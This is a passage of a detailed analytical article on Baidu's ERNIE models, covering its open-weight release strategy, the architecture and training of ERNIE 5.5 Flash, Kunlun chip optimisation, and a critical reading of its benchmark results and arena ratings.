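In 2025, The Decoder called the release a reversal of Baidu's closed approach and wrote that it would let developers build applications without high costs or dependence on one supplier. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CNBC that open models could be as reliable as proprietary ones, according to ETCentric's *Baidu Delivers AI Updates to Search, Open-Sources Ernie 4.5*. In July, Hugging Face added support for ERNIE 4.5 to Transformers, a library many developers use to load models, so they no longer needed Baidu's own code.

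All the ERNIE 4.5 models together, including two later additions, had about 125,000 downloads on Hugging Face in the month before the March 2026 count. The 300-billion and 424-billion-parameter models, with which Baidu had hoped to show its technical lead, accounted for 873 of these, or less than 1%.

The download counts cover only one month, eight or nine months after the release, when newer models had appeared. They leave out ModelScope and Baidu's own download site, which Chinese developers may prefer. Automated systems can also download the same files many times. The text base model with 21 billion parameters had 32,900 downloads but only 30 likes, which suggests that a few such systems produced much of its total. Large models also tend to have fewer downloads because few people can run them. None of this seems enough to explain why the most popular version of the 300-billion-parameter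 model had only 389 downloads that month.

Baidu uploaded most of the models twice, once for its own framework, PaddlePaddle, and once for PyTorch. The PaddlePaddle versions had about 450 downloads in total, compared with nearly 125,000 for the rest. If Baidu also hoped to win users for PaddlePaddle by opening ERNIE, it did not succeed, at least on Hugging Face.

Li had predicted that people would try an open model out of curiosity. The figures fit that prediction better than his hope for broad adoption. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-Thinking, a small reasoning model that Baidu added later in 2025, had 772 likes by March 2026, the most in the collection, but only 636 downloads that month. Likes accumulate, while the download count covers only recent activity, so the difference is consistent with many people looking at the model early on and few continuing to use it.

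### The flagships stayed closed

Baidu returned to closed models for its next flagship. On 13 November 2025, at its annual conference, it presented ERNIE 5.0, which takes in and produces text, images, audio and video. According to VentureBeat, users could access it only through Baidu's chatbot site and the Qianfan API. Baidu charged $0.85 per million input tokens and $3.40 per million output tokens, more than seven times the price of ERNIE 4.5 Turbo.

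Two days before, Baidu had released ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking, a small vision model from the older generation, under Apache 2.0. The model can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons, and it runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. VentureBeat called the combination a "two-track approach", with paid access to the best model and free weights for smaller ones.

Baidu released the full version of ERNIE 5.0 in January 2026. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026), published in February, describes the method, but competitors would need the weights to run the model themselves. Even with the weights, few organisations could have run it, because it has about 2.4 trillion parameters, though less than 3% are active for any one token.

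ERNIE 5.1 followed in May 2026 on Baidu's website and, according to CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1 with pre-training cost at only 6% of industry* (2026), on Qianfan. The weights remained closed, "as with Ernie 5.0" (The Decoder, *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs*). On 9 May it ranked fourth in the world on Search Arena, where people compare the answers of models that can search the web. Outsiders can check such a ranking without the weights, but not Baidu's claim that pre-training cost only 6% as much as for comparable models.

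The claim is plausible because Baidu had already done most of the computation when it trained ERNIE 5.0. It trained ERNIE 5.0 as a family of overlapping models that shared weights but differed in depth and in how many sub-networks they used. It then took one of the smaller members, with about a third of the parameters, and trained it further to make ERNIE 5.1. Li had claimed a similar advantage in April 2024 for the owner of a very strong model.

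ERNIE 5.1 may have stayed closed partly because it began as part of ERNIE 5.0, so publishing its weights would have given away something derived directly from Baidu's most expensive asset. ERNIE 5.5 Flash doesn't pose that problem, because Baidu says it pre-trained the model from scratch. Baidu has not itself given this explanation.

Baidu had not released the weights of either flagship, ERNIE 5.0 or 5.1, by the time of the November 2026 releases. On 5 November, it had Hugging Face collections for ERNIE 5.5 Flash, ERNIE 4.5, ERNIE-Image, Qianfan-VL (models that read images) and Unlimited-OCR, but none for either flagship. A missing collection is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the reports at each launch, and a release of 2.4 trillion parameters is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

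### What Baidu kept opening

Between flagship releases, Baidu released a steady series of smaller open-weight models for particular tasks. Most were for document reading, or optical character recognition (OCR), which now includes rebuilding tables, formulas and charts from a scanned page as well as recognising the letters.

In October 2025, Baidu's PaddlePaddle team released PaddleOCR-VL, which has 0.9 billion parameters and handles 109 languages. *PaddleOCR-VL* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team joined an image-processing component to the smallest ERNIE 4.5 language model. The team released improved versions with the same number of parameters in January and May 2026. All three models are under the Apache 2.0 license.

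Baidu released ERNIE-Image, a text-to-image model, on 15 April 2026, with weights and code under Apache 2.0. It has 8 billion parameters and runs on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. According to CnTechPost's *Baidu open-sources Ernie-Image model, bringing top-tier rendering to consumer GPUs* (2026), its strengths are following complicated instructions and placing legible text in posters and comics. Baidu also released ERNIE-Image-Turbo, a faster version that produces a picture in eight steps.

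Baidu released Unlimited-OCR on 22 June 2026 and its successor on 27 October. Earlier document readers slow down on long files because they process all their previous output again to produce each new word. *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026) describes a way to limit this and keep memory use constant from the first page to the last. In Baidu's tests, the model remained fairly accurate on documents of more than 40 pages. *Unlimited OCR Works 2* (2026) extends the method to hundreds of pages, with a model of 3 billion parameters that uses only half a billion at a time.

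Baidu built on DeepSeek's open work, presenting the first version as an attempt to take DeepSeek-OCR one step further. On the project page, *Unlimited-OCR* (2026), Baidu thanks DeepSeek for its models and ideas. The page lists no licence for either version, so a company would need to check the terms included with the files. Baidu began selling the second version through its cloud in November, three weeks after releasing the weights for free.

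### Was November 2026 a sudden reversal?

The table lists Baidu's main releases from March 2025 to October 2026. "Closed" means Baidu had not published the model's weights by the end of that period.

| Model | First available | Total parameters | Weights published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 (ten models) | March 2025 | 0.3 to 424 billion | 30 June 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| ERNIE X1 | March 2025 | Undisclosed | Closed | – |
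| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-Thinking | 2025 | 21 billion | 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | October 2025 | 0.9 billion | October 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking | November 2025 | 28 billion | 11 November 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| ERNIE 5.0 | November 2025 | About 2.4 trillion | Closed | – |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | January 2026 | 0.9 billion | 29 January 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| ERNIE-Image | April 2026 | 8 billion | 15 April 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
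| ERNIE 5.1 | May 2026 | About 800 billion | Closed | – |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | May 2026 | 0.9 billion | 28 May 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Unlimited-OCR | June 2026 | 3 billion | 22 June 2026 | None named on project page |
| Unlimited OCR 2 | October 2026 | 3 billion | 27 October 2026 | None named on project page |

After June 2025, Baidu chose which models to open based on their commercial value. It kept both new flagships closed and opened models that were small, specialised or based on the previous generation. ERNIE 4.5 was an exception, since Baidu opened it while it was still the company's newest generation and Li was calling it the best they had ever made.

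Baidu reversed its strategy in February 2025 and carried out the change that June, so ChinaTechNews was wrong to present the release of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base as a strategic reversal, if it meant that Baidu had been a closed company until then. Baidu had also already released a model of this size. The largest text model in the 2025 release had 300 billion parameters, slightly more than ERNIE 5.5 Flash, and used more than three times as many parameters for each token as ERNIE 5.5 Flash does.

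The stronger case is that November 2026 was a change from the sixteen months before it. In that time Baidu had opened no ERNIE model with more than 28 billion parameters and none from the fifth generation. Someone looking only at 5.0 and 5.1 could reasonably have concluded that opening ERNIE 4.5 had been a one-off response to DeepSeek. ERNIE 5.5 Flash was the first sign that Baidu would again open a large general-purpose model from its current generation, although this time it chose a Flash model rather than its best one.

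Baidu had become slightly more cautious about licensing. In 2025 it released even its largest base models under Apache 2.0, so developers could build on them without reading an unfamiliar contract, but it released the November 2026 base model under its own agreement.

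## How does the model work, and what makes it cheap to run?

ERNIE 5.5 Flash is a transformer, like nearly all large language models. It represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers and passes the list through 43 layers that adjust it. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the token by itself. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

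A provider therefore pays for the computing power to run 43 layers for every token, and for the memory to hold the weights and a record of the earlier text. When a model writes one token at a time, the chips often spend longer fetching numbers from memory than calculating with them. Most of Baidu's design choices reduce the cost of either computation or memory.

### 512 experts, eleven at a time

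In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores a set of small feed-forward networks, called experts, for each token and selects the few with the highest scores. Each layer of ERNIE 5.5 Flash after the first has 512 experts, and each token uses ten of them. Every token also goes through one shared expert, which can learn what is useful for all text so that the others don't each have to. The first layer has a conventional feed-forward network, which every token uses in full.

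The division of work among the experts emerges during training and often matches no topic that a person would recognize. Despite the name "expert", nobody assigns them subjects such as law or chemistry.

Each token uses 10 of the 512 selectable experts in a layer, about 2%, but 14 billion of the model's 280 billion parameters, or 5%. According to Baidu's published dimensions, each expert works on lists of 2,048 numbers. If an expert has the usual three matrices, it contains 3 × 2,048 × 2,048 parameters, about 12.6 million. The selectable experts in 42 layers then hold about 271 billion parameters, nearly the whole model, and a token uses only 5.3 billion of them. Most of the other 9 billion or so parameters it uses are in parts that process every token, such as attention and the shared experts.

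Each layer first shortens a token's list from 4,096 numbers to 2,048, then runs the ten experts on the shorter list and expands their combined result. According to 智东西, this roughly halves both the experts' computation and the data traffic between chips. Providers usually spread the experts over several chips, so each token's list has to travel to the chips that hold its ten experts.

### Why one router often chooses badly

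A router scores each expert by multiplying the token's 4,096 numbers by 4,096 learned weights for that expert and adding up the results. A sigmoid function converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The ten experts with the highest scores process the token, and their scores determine how much each one contributes.

This method can overlook useful experts because training adjusts only the parts of a model that affected its prediction. If the router ranks a useful expert eleventh, that expert is not used for the token, so training cannot show that it would have done better. Meanwhile, the tenth-ranked expert improves at similar tokens, which makes the router more likely to choose it again. Developers already correct for a related problem, in which a few experts receive most of the tokens. ERNIE 5.5 Flash adjusts the scores during selection to favor underused experts. This evens out the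 load but does not help identify which expert suits a token best.

Baidu's remedy is to use several routers that start from different random numbers. Each router scores all 512 experts, and the layer adds up each expert's scores before it chooses. Suppose two routers give expert A scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and give expert B 0.45 each. A wins by 1.0 to 0.9 because one router scored it very highly. If A's first score were 0.7, B would win by 0.9 to 0.8. The layer has to add the scores after the sigmoid, because the routers' outputs before it are linear and adding them would be equivalent to using one router.

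Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2026), of Baidu's ERNIE team, tested this in *Multi-View Latent MoE* on a research model with 10 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. For a sample of tokens, they ran all 256 experts in each layer instead of just the chosen eight. They ranked the experts by output size relative to each expert's own average, and compared this ranking with the router's. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, a single router scored 0.1245 and two routers together scored 0.1346.

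The agreement was very weak before and remained so, although Baidu's release page calls the improvement noticeable. In the layer with the largest relative gain, it rose from 0.06 to 0.10, and in seven of the 24 layers it didn't rise at all. Output size is also only a proxy for an expert's usefulness, because a large output can make the prediction worse.

The second router also raised the average score on nine tests from 33.07% to 33.69%. About half of that gain came from GPQA, a set of a few hundred hard science questions with four options each, where the score rose from 30.0% to 32.9%. Both scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing. On the other eight tests, the average gain was about a third of a percentage point.

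Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is better evidence. The second router lowered it by about 0.0057, while two nearly identical training runs differed by at most 0.0012, so the benefit is probably real but small. The second router also requires very little extra memory or computation, since it adds only 0.06% to the parameters and the number of experts per token stays the same.

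The larger gain of 1.18 points in the paper's abstract comes from a fuller version of the method, which also gives each expert its own blend of two shortened lists, but Baidu's description of ERNIE 5.5 Flash mentions only the routers. Zhao and colleagues tested only one model size with one random seed, so their results are weak evidence about a model 28 times as large.

### A million tokens in the cache

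Attention lets the model use earlier text. Each layer computes a key and a value for every token. The key works like the label on a file and the value like its contents. For a new token, the layer computes a query, compares it with the earlier keys and blends their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query more closely. ERNIE 5.5 Flash has 64 attention heads in each layer, which make separate comparisons in parallel.

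The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the program stores them in the KV cache rather than computing them again. The cache grows with every token. Without compression, each layer would store a key and a value of 256 numbers for each of its 64 heads, or 64 × 256 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, a million tokens in 43 layers would take up 2.8 terabytes, five times as much memory as the weights. Each user with a very long document would need a separate cache.

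Six of the 43 layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one short list of numbers for each token. The layer can reconstruct the keys and values for all its heads from that list. In the research model that Zhao and colleagues used, each list has 576 numbers.

The other 37 layers use heavily compressed attention (HCA), which combines each block of 128 tokens, about a paragraph of English, into a single entry. An HCA layer uses all these entries plus a short window of recent uncompressed tokens, so it covers the entire text, but only coarsely outside that window. For a long contract, the entries might preserve the fact that the early pages deal with payment but lose the exact sum. The six MLA layers still have the tokens for the sum.

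| | Layers | Entries per layer at a million tokens | Entries in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCA | 37 | about 7,800 | about 0.3 million |
| MLA | 6 | 1 million | 6 million |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash | 43 | – | about 6.3 million |
| If every layer kept every token | 43 | 1 million | 43 million |

The hybrid design reduces the number of entries by about 85%. Memory doesn't fall by quite the same proportion, because the entries differ in size. Baidu gave the HCA layers heads of 512 numbers and the MLA layers heads of 256, so an HCA entry may well be larger. But HCA entries make up less than 5% of the total, and doubling their size would change little. If every entry had 576 numbers at 16 bits, the cache would take up about 7 gigabytes instead of 50. (These figures leave out the short windows of recent tokens.)

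The 85% overstates Baidu's advantage over its competitors, because few developers would now build a million-token model in which every layer keeps an entry for every token. A more realistic alternative is compressed sparse attention (CSA), which combines every four tokens into one entry. Baidu could have used 24 CSA layers and stored the same number of entries as in its six MLA layers. Baidu says that a few full layers worked better in pre-training comparisons with caches of similar size, but it gives no figures.

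With full attention, each of the six layers that keep every token would have to compare each new token with a million entries. ERNIE 5.5 Flash avoids most of this work with sparse attention (DSA). A small component called an indexer gives each earlier position a rough score, and the full calculation uses only a fixed number of the best-scoring positions, so that calculation doesn't grow with the text. The indexer's own work still grows because it has to score every position, and the cache doesn't shrink because the next token may need different positions. According to Baidu, the sparse layers reached the same pre-training loss as full attention and trained substantially faster.

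An HCA layer holds about 1,000 compressed entries at 128,000 tokens, the longest sequence length used in pre-training. At a million tokens it holds about 8,000, so attention has to pick out the relevant entries from a much larger set than in pre-training.

Baidu also changed how the layer handles the heads' outputs. Many recent models multiply these outputs by a learned gate, which can strengthen or weaken them. ERNIE 5.5 Flash computes this gate from a compressed form of the query, which needs 75% fewer weights. *Virtual Head Attention* (2026) describes a further step that mixes information between heads by adding a correction, *BA*ᵀ*Y*, to their outputs, *Y*, where *A* and *B* are narrow tables of learned numbers. *B* starts at zero, so the step has no effect at first and training introduces the mixing gradually. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, adding this step to another form of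 mixing improved results by 1.19%.

Much of the architecture comes from other developers' published research. DeepSeek introduced MLA in 2024 and DSA in 2025. The shortened lists for experts come from LatentMoE, a design by Nvidia researchers. Baidu also used a more stable version of LatentMoE, which Zhao and colleagues credit to the team behind the Kimi models, a Chinese competitor. In 2024, Robin Li argued that outsiders do little to improve an open model, but Baidu was itself an outsider when it used its competitors' published methods in this model.

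### Several tokens in one pass

A language model normally has to finish one token before it starts the next. With a single user, most of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle, because the chip fetches billions of weights for each token and does very little arithmetic with each one. Processing four tokens together can take only slightly longer than processing one, because the chip can use many of the same weights for all four.

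Speculative decoding takes advantage of this. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens. The main model then checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects, which it replaces with its own token. If it accepts them all, it adds one more. Bad predictions waste some time, but under the standard acceptance rules they don't change the quality of the text.

The average gain depends on how many guesses the draft model makes, *k*, and on the chance that the main model accepts each one, *a*, provided it has accepted those before it. A pass always produces one token from the main model. The first guess adds another with probability *a*, the second with probability *a*², because both have to be right, and so on:

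expected tokens per pass = 1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*ᵏ = (1 − *a*ᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − *a*)

With three guesses and a hypothetical acceptance rate of 80%, the model produces an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 2.95, tokens per pass. Five guesses raise the average only to about 3.69, because a guess counts only if all the earlier ones were right.

Many developers attach a separate module that learns during training to predict tokens further ahead and can later serve as the draft model. Baidu dropped this module and uses its own method, ECHO, in which the model's last layer predicts both the next token and those further ahead. The title of Baidu's paper, which Local Model Watch lists as *ECHO: Efficient Causal Self-Recursion Beyond Auxiliary Multi-Token Prediction*, suggests that the layer takes its own output as input.

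ECHO affects training as well as speed. Training on the extra prediction adjusts the parameters that also generate the next token, whereas with a separate module it mainly adjusts that module. 智东西 reports that Baidu found clear gains in reasoning and coding with ECHO. When generating text, the last layer can draft several tokens in a row, although it learned to predict only one extra token in pre-training. Baidu says the model accepts more of these drafted tokens than it does from a separate module trained in the same way.

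Drafting takes little compute because it uses one layer out of 43. Drafting three tokens adds about 7% to the layer computations, plus the work of turning each result into a token. But a mixture-of-experts model gains less from speculative decoding than the formula suggests, because processing four tokens in one pass may require up to forty different experts in each layer, instead of ten for a single token, and the chip has to fetch the weights of all of them.

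### Four-bit experts

Storing every parameter in 4 bits would shrink the weights from 560 gigabytes to 140. The actual saving is slightly smaller because the Preview's smallest version stores only the experts in 4 bits, according to *低调追赶的文心，一口气打出了快、省、开源三张牌* (2026), an article on the technology news site Leiphone (雷峰网).

A closer estimate counts the experts' 271 billion parameters separately from the other 9 billion. vLLM lists the format as MXFP4, which adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 four-bit weights, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. The experts then need about 144 gigabytes. If the other parameters stay at 16 bits, they add 19 gigabytes, for a total of about 163.

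This agrees well with the 200 gigabytes that vLLM lists. vLLM's 16-bit figure is about 23% higher than the size of the weights, and dividing 200 by 1.23 to remove the same margin also gives about 163 gigabytes.

For a single user, 4-bit experts increase speed less than these figures suggest. Only 5.3 billion of the 14 billion parameters used for each token are in the selectable experts, so the chips fetch about 20 gigabytes per token instead of 28. But on a busy server, hundreds of users' tokens together need almost all the experts, so the smaller format cuts the data the chips fetch by around 70%. A cloud provider therefore gains more from it than a company that runs the model for a few employees, which adds to the cost advantage of shared servers that Li described in 2024.

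### How much computing did pre-training take?

A common rule puts the number of operations in a training run at six times the active parameters times the number of tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. For ERNIE 5.5 Flash, the rule gives:

6 × 14 billion × 33.5 trillion ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations

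A model that used all 280 billion parameters for every token would have needed twenty times as much.

The run would have taken about 20 days on 10,000 P800 chips from Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip subsidiary, if Baidu had used 47% of their top speed. That is the share of its chips' capacity it used when training the largest ERNIE 4.5 language model. 快科技's *百度昆仑芯M100首次展出* (2026) gives the P800's top speed as 345 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The real run may have used other chips, and Baidu did part of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which many chips process faster.

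The rule is approximate and leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which take more computation as texts get longer. These should add only a little to the total here, because most layers compress the earlier text and Baidu lengthened the training texts gradually. The estimate also leaves out the extra predictions for ECHO, any experiments or failed runs, and the post-training that turned the Base into the Preview.

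The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Pre-training ERNIE 5.5 Flash took about 28% of that. The law also counts later training, so the Preview would exceed the threshold if its post-training took more than two and a half times as much computing as its pre-training. That is unlikely for a Flash model, though outsiders can't rule it out. The threshold matters especially for openly licensed models, which the Act exempts from some documentation duties only if they don't pose systemic risk.

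### What Baidu trained it on

Baidu built the pre-training data around web pages, code and long documents, according to 智东西, which gives no proportions. Baidu collected web text in many languages and used other models to filter it for quality.

The code includes finished programs and records of how programmers changed their software, such as bug reports, proposed changes, reviewers' comments and fixes that passed automated tests. These records show the kind of work an agent must do to fix existing software, and finished programs show much less of it.

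Some of the long documents are natural texts that Baidu selected because their later parts depend on much earlier ones. Baidu made others by joining a text to passages with similar meanings, as distractions. It also generated questions that require the model to find and combine facts from distant parts of a text. A model can't answer these from a rough impression of the text, so they probably help the six MLA layers learn to retrieve details that the other 37 lose.

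The model's new tokenizer splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, starting from the right, so 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567, as it would with commas. Splitting from the left gives 123, 456 and 7, and the value of each group then depends on how many digits follow it. Grouping from the right should make arithmetic easier for the model to learn.

雷峰网 reports that Baidu post-trained the Preview on code using more than 14 million executable tasks, along with records of agents working in several software frameworks. A computer can run the solutions to executable tasks, so it can often check automatically whether they work.

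The office training covered finance, law and other fields. 东方财富网's *文心全新开源模型发布，游戏开发、3D建模能力出色* (2026), which reprints an article from Southern Metropolis Daily, reports 300,000 workspaces and 10 million reference files of more than 40 types, an average of 33 files per workspace. Some workspaces represented one person's folder, with 10 to 100 files, and others a company's collection of a thousand or more. The model had to produce spreadsheets, documents and presentations from these files. This is closer to real office work than answering a question with all the necessary facts in the prompt, because the model first has to find the right files.

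For 3D work, Baidu trained the model to use Blender and computer-aided design programs, but neither article says how much data this took. The model also learned to reuse existing objects in new scenes. For video, Baidu built more than 150,000 simulated environments in which the model can plan a film, write the script and storyboard, gather pictures and add voices. The finished films total about 5,300 minutes, or about two seconds per environment, so most environments can't have produced a complete film. If a typical film lasted two minutes, like one of Baidu's demonstrations, there would be about 2,650 films.

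All these figures come from Baidu, and they measure quantity. Neither article explains how Baidu judged the quality of a film or presentation, which is much harder to automate than testing a program.

### ERNIE Evolve and the Kunlun chips

On 9 November, two days before the Preview came out, Baidu announced ERNIE Evolve, an automated research system it had used to speed up the Preview on the Kunlun P800 chip. Each chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, so three can hold the model's 4-bit version.

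According to 雷峰网, Evolve worked for about 168 hours on low-latency use, where the aim is to answer each user as fast as possible, and raised the writing speed to 623.6% of the starting level. In a separate result for deterministic running, in which the same input always gives the same output, tokens written per second rose to 133.7% of the baseline. 雷峰网 also reports that the average time per token fell by 26%. This is probably the same improvement measured differently, because 1.337 times as many tokens per second means about 25% less time per token. Accuracy did not fall.

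雷峰网 doesn't describe the baseline for the sixfold gain, so the gain is hard to judge. ERNIE 5.5 Flash has an unusual design, and the first software to run a new design on a particular chip often uses the hardware poorly. Large improvements are easier to find then than after a year of work on the code. The low-latency result also applies to one way of using the chip, and doesn't mean the same server can handle six times as many customers.

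Baidu describes Evolve as its first use of recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that helps build better AI. Evolve improved how the model runs but did not make it more capable. This can still help indirectly to build better models, because post-training requires a model to attempt huge numbers of tasks, and a faster model can attempt more of them in the same time.

People who download the weights to run on Nvidia chips don't get Evolve's speed-up, because low-level code tuned for the P800 doesn't work on another maker's hardware. They depend on the developers of vLLM and SGLang to make similar improvements for Nvidia chips.

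## How good is the model?

By Baidu's own measurements, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview is about as good as Tencent's Hy4 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, two recent Chinese competitors, and clearly better than Zhipu's GLM-5.3. There is less evidence from outside Baidu. The most useful is a public vote on web pages, in which the Preview came second among open-weight models.

### The Base against three other base models

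Baidu tested the Base and the Preview on different tasks and against different rivals, so the scores of one can't be used to judge the other. Because a base model can't yet follow instructions, testers usually show it a few solved examples and let it continue the pattern, which measures what it learned in pre-training. Most of the Preview's tests require it to use tools to complete a task, and those results also depend heavily on post-training.

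Baidu compared the Base with three base models of similar size: DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base (284 billion parameters, 13 billion active), Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base (295 billion, 21 billion active) and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base (310 billion, 15 billion active). 智东西 reports that ERNIE led in several areas and did especially well in reasoning, coding, academic subjects and long texts. According to 第一财经, Baidu also claims the best results for a model of this size in knowledge, mathematics and languages other than Chinese and English.

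"Best for its size" means that ERNIE scored higher than three other models on a number of tests, and neither outlet reports that it won them all. Its lead over Tencent's model is the most impressive, because ERNIE uses a third fewer parameters for each token. 智东西 says only that ERNIE's results on six long-text benchmarks are good, which is still useful to know because only six of the model's layers keep every token.

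The models Baidu compared the Base with were also getting old. Later in November, it compared the Preview with newer ones, Hy4 and a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash numbered 1017, which suggests a release on 17 October. Baidu may have had no newer base models to use, since developers don't publish one for every version. Still, a company choosing a model to train further can't conclude from this comparison that the Base beats the newest alternatives.

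### The Preview's scores

Baidu published results on eight benchmarks for agents and office work when it launched the Preview. The table shows six of them, using the model card scores as reproduced by Local Model Watch. Higher scores are better. Some rivals have two scores, and the stars are explained below.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Hy4 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
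|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical jobs by typing commands | 46.5 | 42.3 / 40.9* | 44.4 / 42.4* | 41.8 / 38.8* | 35.8 / 37.9* |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Carry out software engineering tasks | 71.2 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| AutomationBench | Run business processes across several applications | 61.9 | 60.5 / 57.2* | 56.2 / 55.2* | 48.2 / 50.7* | 48.8 / 48.7* |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Do long assignments from banking, consulting and law | 64.2 | 69.8 / 43.9* | 77.6 / 75.0* | 56.6 / 59.2* | 52.8 / 52.9* |
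| SpreadsheetBench V2 | Edit and build spreadsheets | 36.4 | 34.7* | 34.5* | 32.7* | 31.5* |
| OfficeQA Pro V2 | Find and calculate answers from large sets of documents | 67.9 | 63.4* | 63.8* | 59.3* | 64.4* |

The other two are DRACO, which tests research reports written from web sources, and Agents' Last Exam, a set of difficult professional tasks. According to 雷峰网, the Preview ranked first on AutomationBench and SpreadsheetBench and second on DeepSWE, APEX-Agents, DRACO and OfficeQA in Baidu's launch chart. Baidu called the scores "competitive", which the outlet considered restrained.

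These rankings don't match the table, mainly because the two comparisons include different models. Local Model Watch left out some columns of the model card and gave priority to open-weight rivals. The Preview leads the table on OfficeQA but came second in the launch chart, so a model missing from the table probably beat it. On Terminal-Bench it leads the table but was neither first nor second at launch, so at least two missing models probably beat it there. On DeepSWE, the Preview placed higher at launch than in the table, where it is third at best because Hy4 and DeepSeek both beat it. Either the launch chart lacked one of them or it used a different score.

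The Preview's leads in the table are smaller than its deficits. It leads the next model by 1.4 points on AutomationBench, 1.7 on SpreadsheetBench, 2.1 on Terminal-Bench and 3.5 on OfficeQA. It trails the best model by 5.8 points on DeepSWE and 13.4 on APEX-Agents. A lead of one or two points could easily be due to chance. On a benchmark with 300 tasks, for example, a model that succeeds 60% of the time would typically score almost three points higher or lower on another set of similar tasks.

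Local Model Watch lists thirteen benchmarks from the card. With equal weight for each, and the unstarred score used where there are two, Hy4 averages 67.3, the Preview 66.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 65.3, GLM-5.3 59.9 and GLM-5.3-Flash 58.9. The first three are close together and the two GLM models are well behind, though an average of such different tests is a crude measure.

Results on the seven benchmarks outside the table follow the same pattern. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, the Preview scored 87.4, behind Hy4 (91.8) and well ahead of DeepSeek (80.3). On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, it scored 46.4 without tools, compared with 46.7 for Hy4. GLM-5.3-Flash beat the Preview on only one of the thirteen benchmarks, Toolathlon, which tests long sequences of tool use.

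AA-LCR is the test most relevant to the model's design, because its questions require a model to combine facts from long documents. In the original version, each question comes with about 100,000 tokens of text. The Preview scored 79.0, below DeepSeek (82.7), Hy4 (80.0) and GLM-5.3 (79.7). The gaps are small, so the compressed cache doesn't seem to have done much harm at this length. But the result is only weak evidence of how the Preview handles a million tokens, eight times the longest text in its pre-training.

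### Who measured the rivals?

雷峰网 explains that the starred scores in Baidu's launch chart are the vendor's own evaluations (厂商自评). The phrase doesn't specify which vendor, so it could mean that each rival tested its own model. But if stars mean the same thing in the model card, the scores there suggest that Baidu ran the starred tests. The Preview's own scores have no stars, although they certainly come from its maker. In 13 of the 19 cases where a rival has two scores, the starred one is lower, and developers rarely publish the worse of two results. On SpreadsheetBench and OfficeQA, all four rivals have only a starred score, as expected if their makers had published nothing and Baidu had run the models itself.

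The unstarred scores, including all the rivals' scores on DeepSWE, therefore probably come from the rivals' makers or the benchmarks' organisers. If so, Baidu ran all the tests behind the Preview's wins on SpreadsheetBench and OfficeQA, both for its own model and for the others.

This is a legitimate way to fill in missing results, but an agent's score also depends on the software around the model, including the tools it provides, how many steps it allows and how it handles a failed command. Developers tune this setup for their own model and have little reason to do the same for a competitor's. DeepSeek's two scores on APEX-Agents, 69.8 and 43.9, are almost 26 points apart for what should be the same model. Whether the Preview's 64.2 is clearly worse or far better than DeepSeek's result depends on which of those scores is right.

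The choice of scores also affects the overall comparison. The Preview beats DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on nine of the thirteen benchmarks if we use the unstarred scores where they exist, and on eleven if we use the scores Baidu probably measured. Hy4 beats the Preview on eight of the thirteen in both cases.

### What a rating of 1668 means

Code Arena's web-development ranking is a better check on Baidu, because the company doesn't choose the tasks or judge the answers. A user describes a web page or small web application, two anonymous models each build it, and the user tries both versions and votes for the better one.

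The site turns these votes into ratings with a formula familiar from chess. If model A is rated *d* points above model B, then, leaving ties aside:

A's expected share of the votes = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

If two models have equal ratings, each is expected to get 50% of the votes when they are matched against each other. With a gap of 100 points, the higher-rated model is expected to get about 64%, and with a gap of 200, about 76%. A computer finds the ratings whose predictions best fit all the votes so far. Two models can therefore be compared even if they have never been matched directly, as long as both have been matched against some of the same models.

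Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change the predictions. 钛媒体's *实测百度文心5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) reports that the Preview had 1668 points by 12 November, ranking second among open-weight models and fourth among Chinese ones. The article names Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max as Chinese models ahead of the Preview and describes both as larger. Without their ratings, we can't tell whether users preferred them slightly or by a wide margin.

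Three Chinese models ranked ahead of the Preview, but only one open-weight model from any country did, so at least two of those three Chinese models must have been closed. Neither the Chinese ranking nor the open-weight ranking includes closed American models, and the Preview's place in the full table could therefore be well below fourth.

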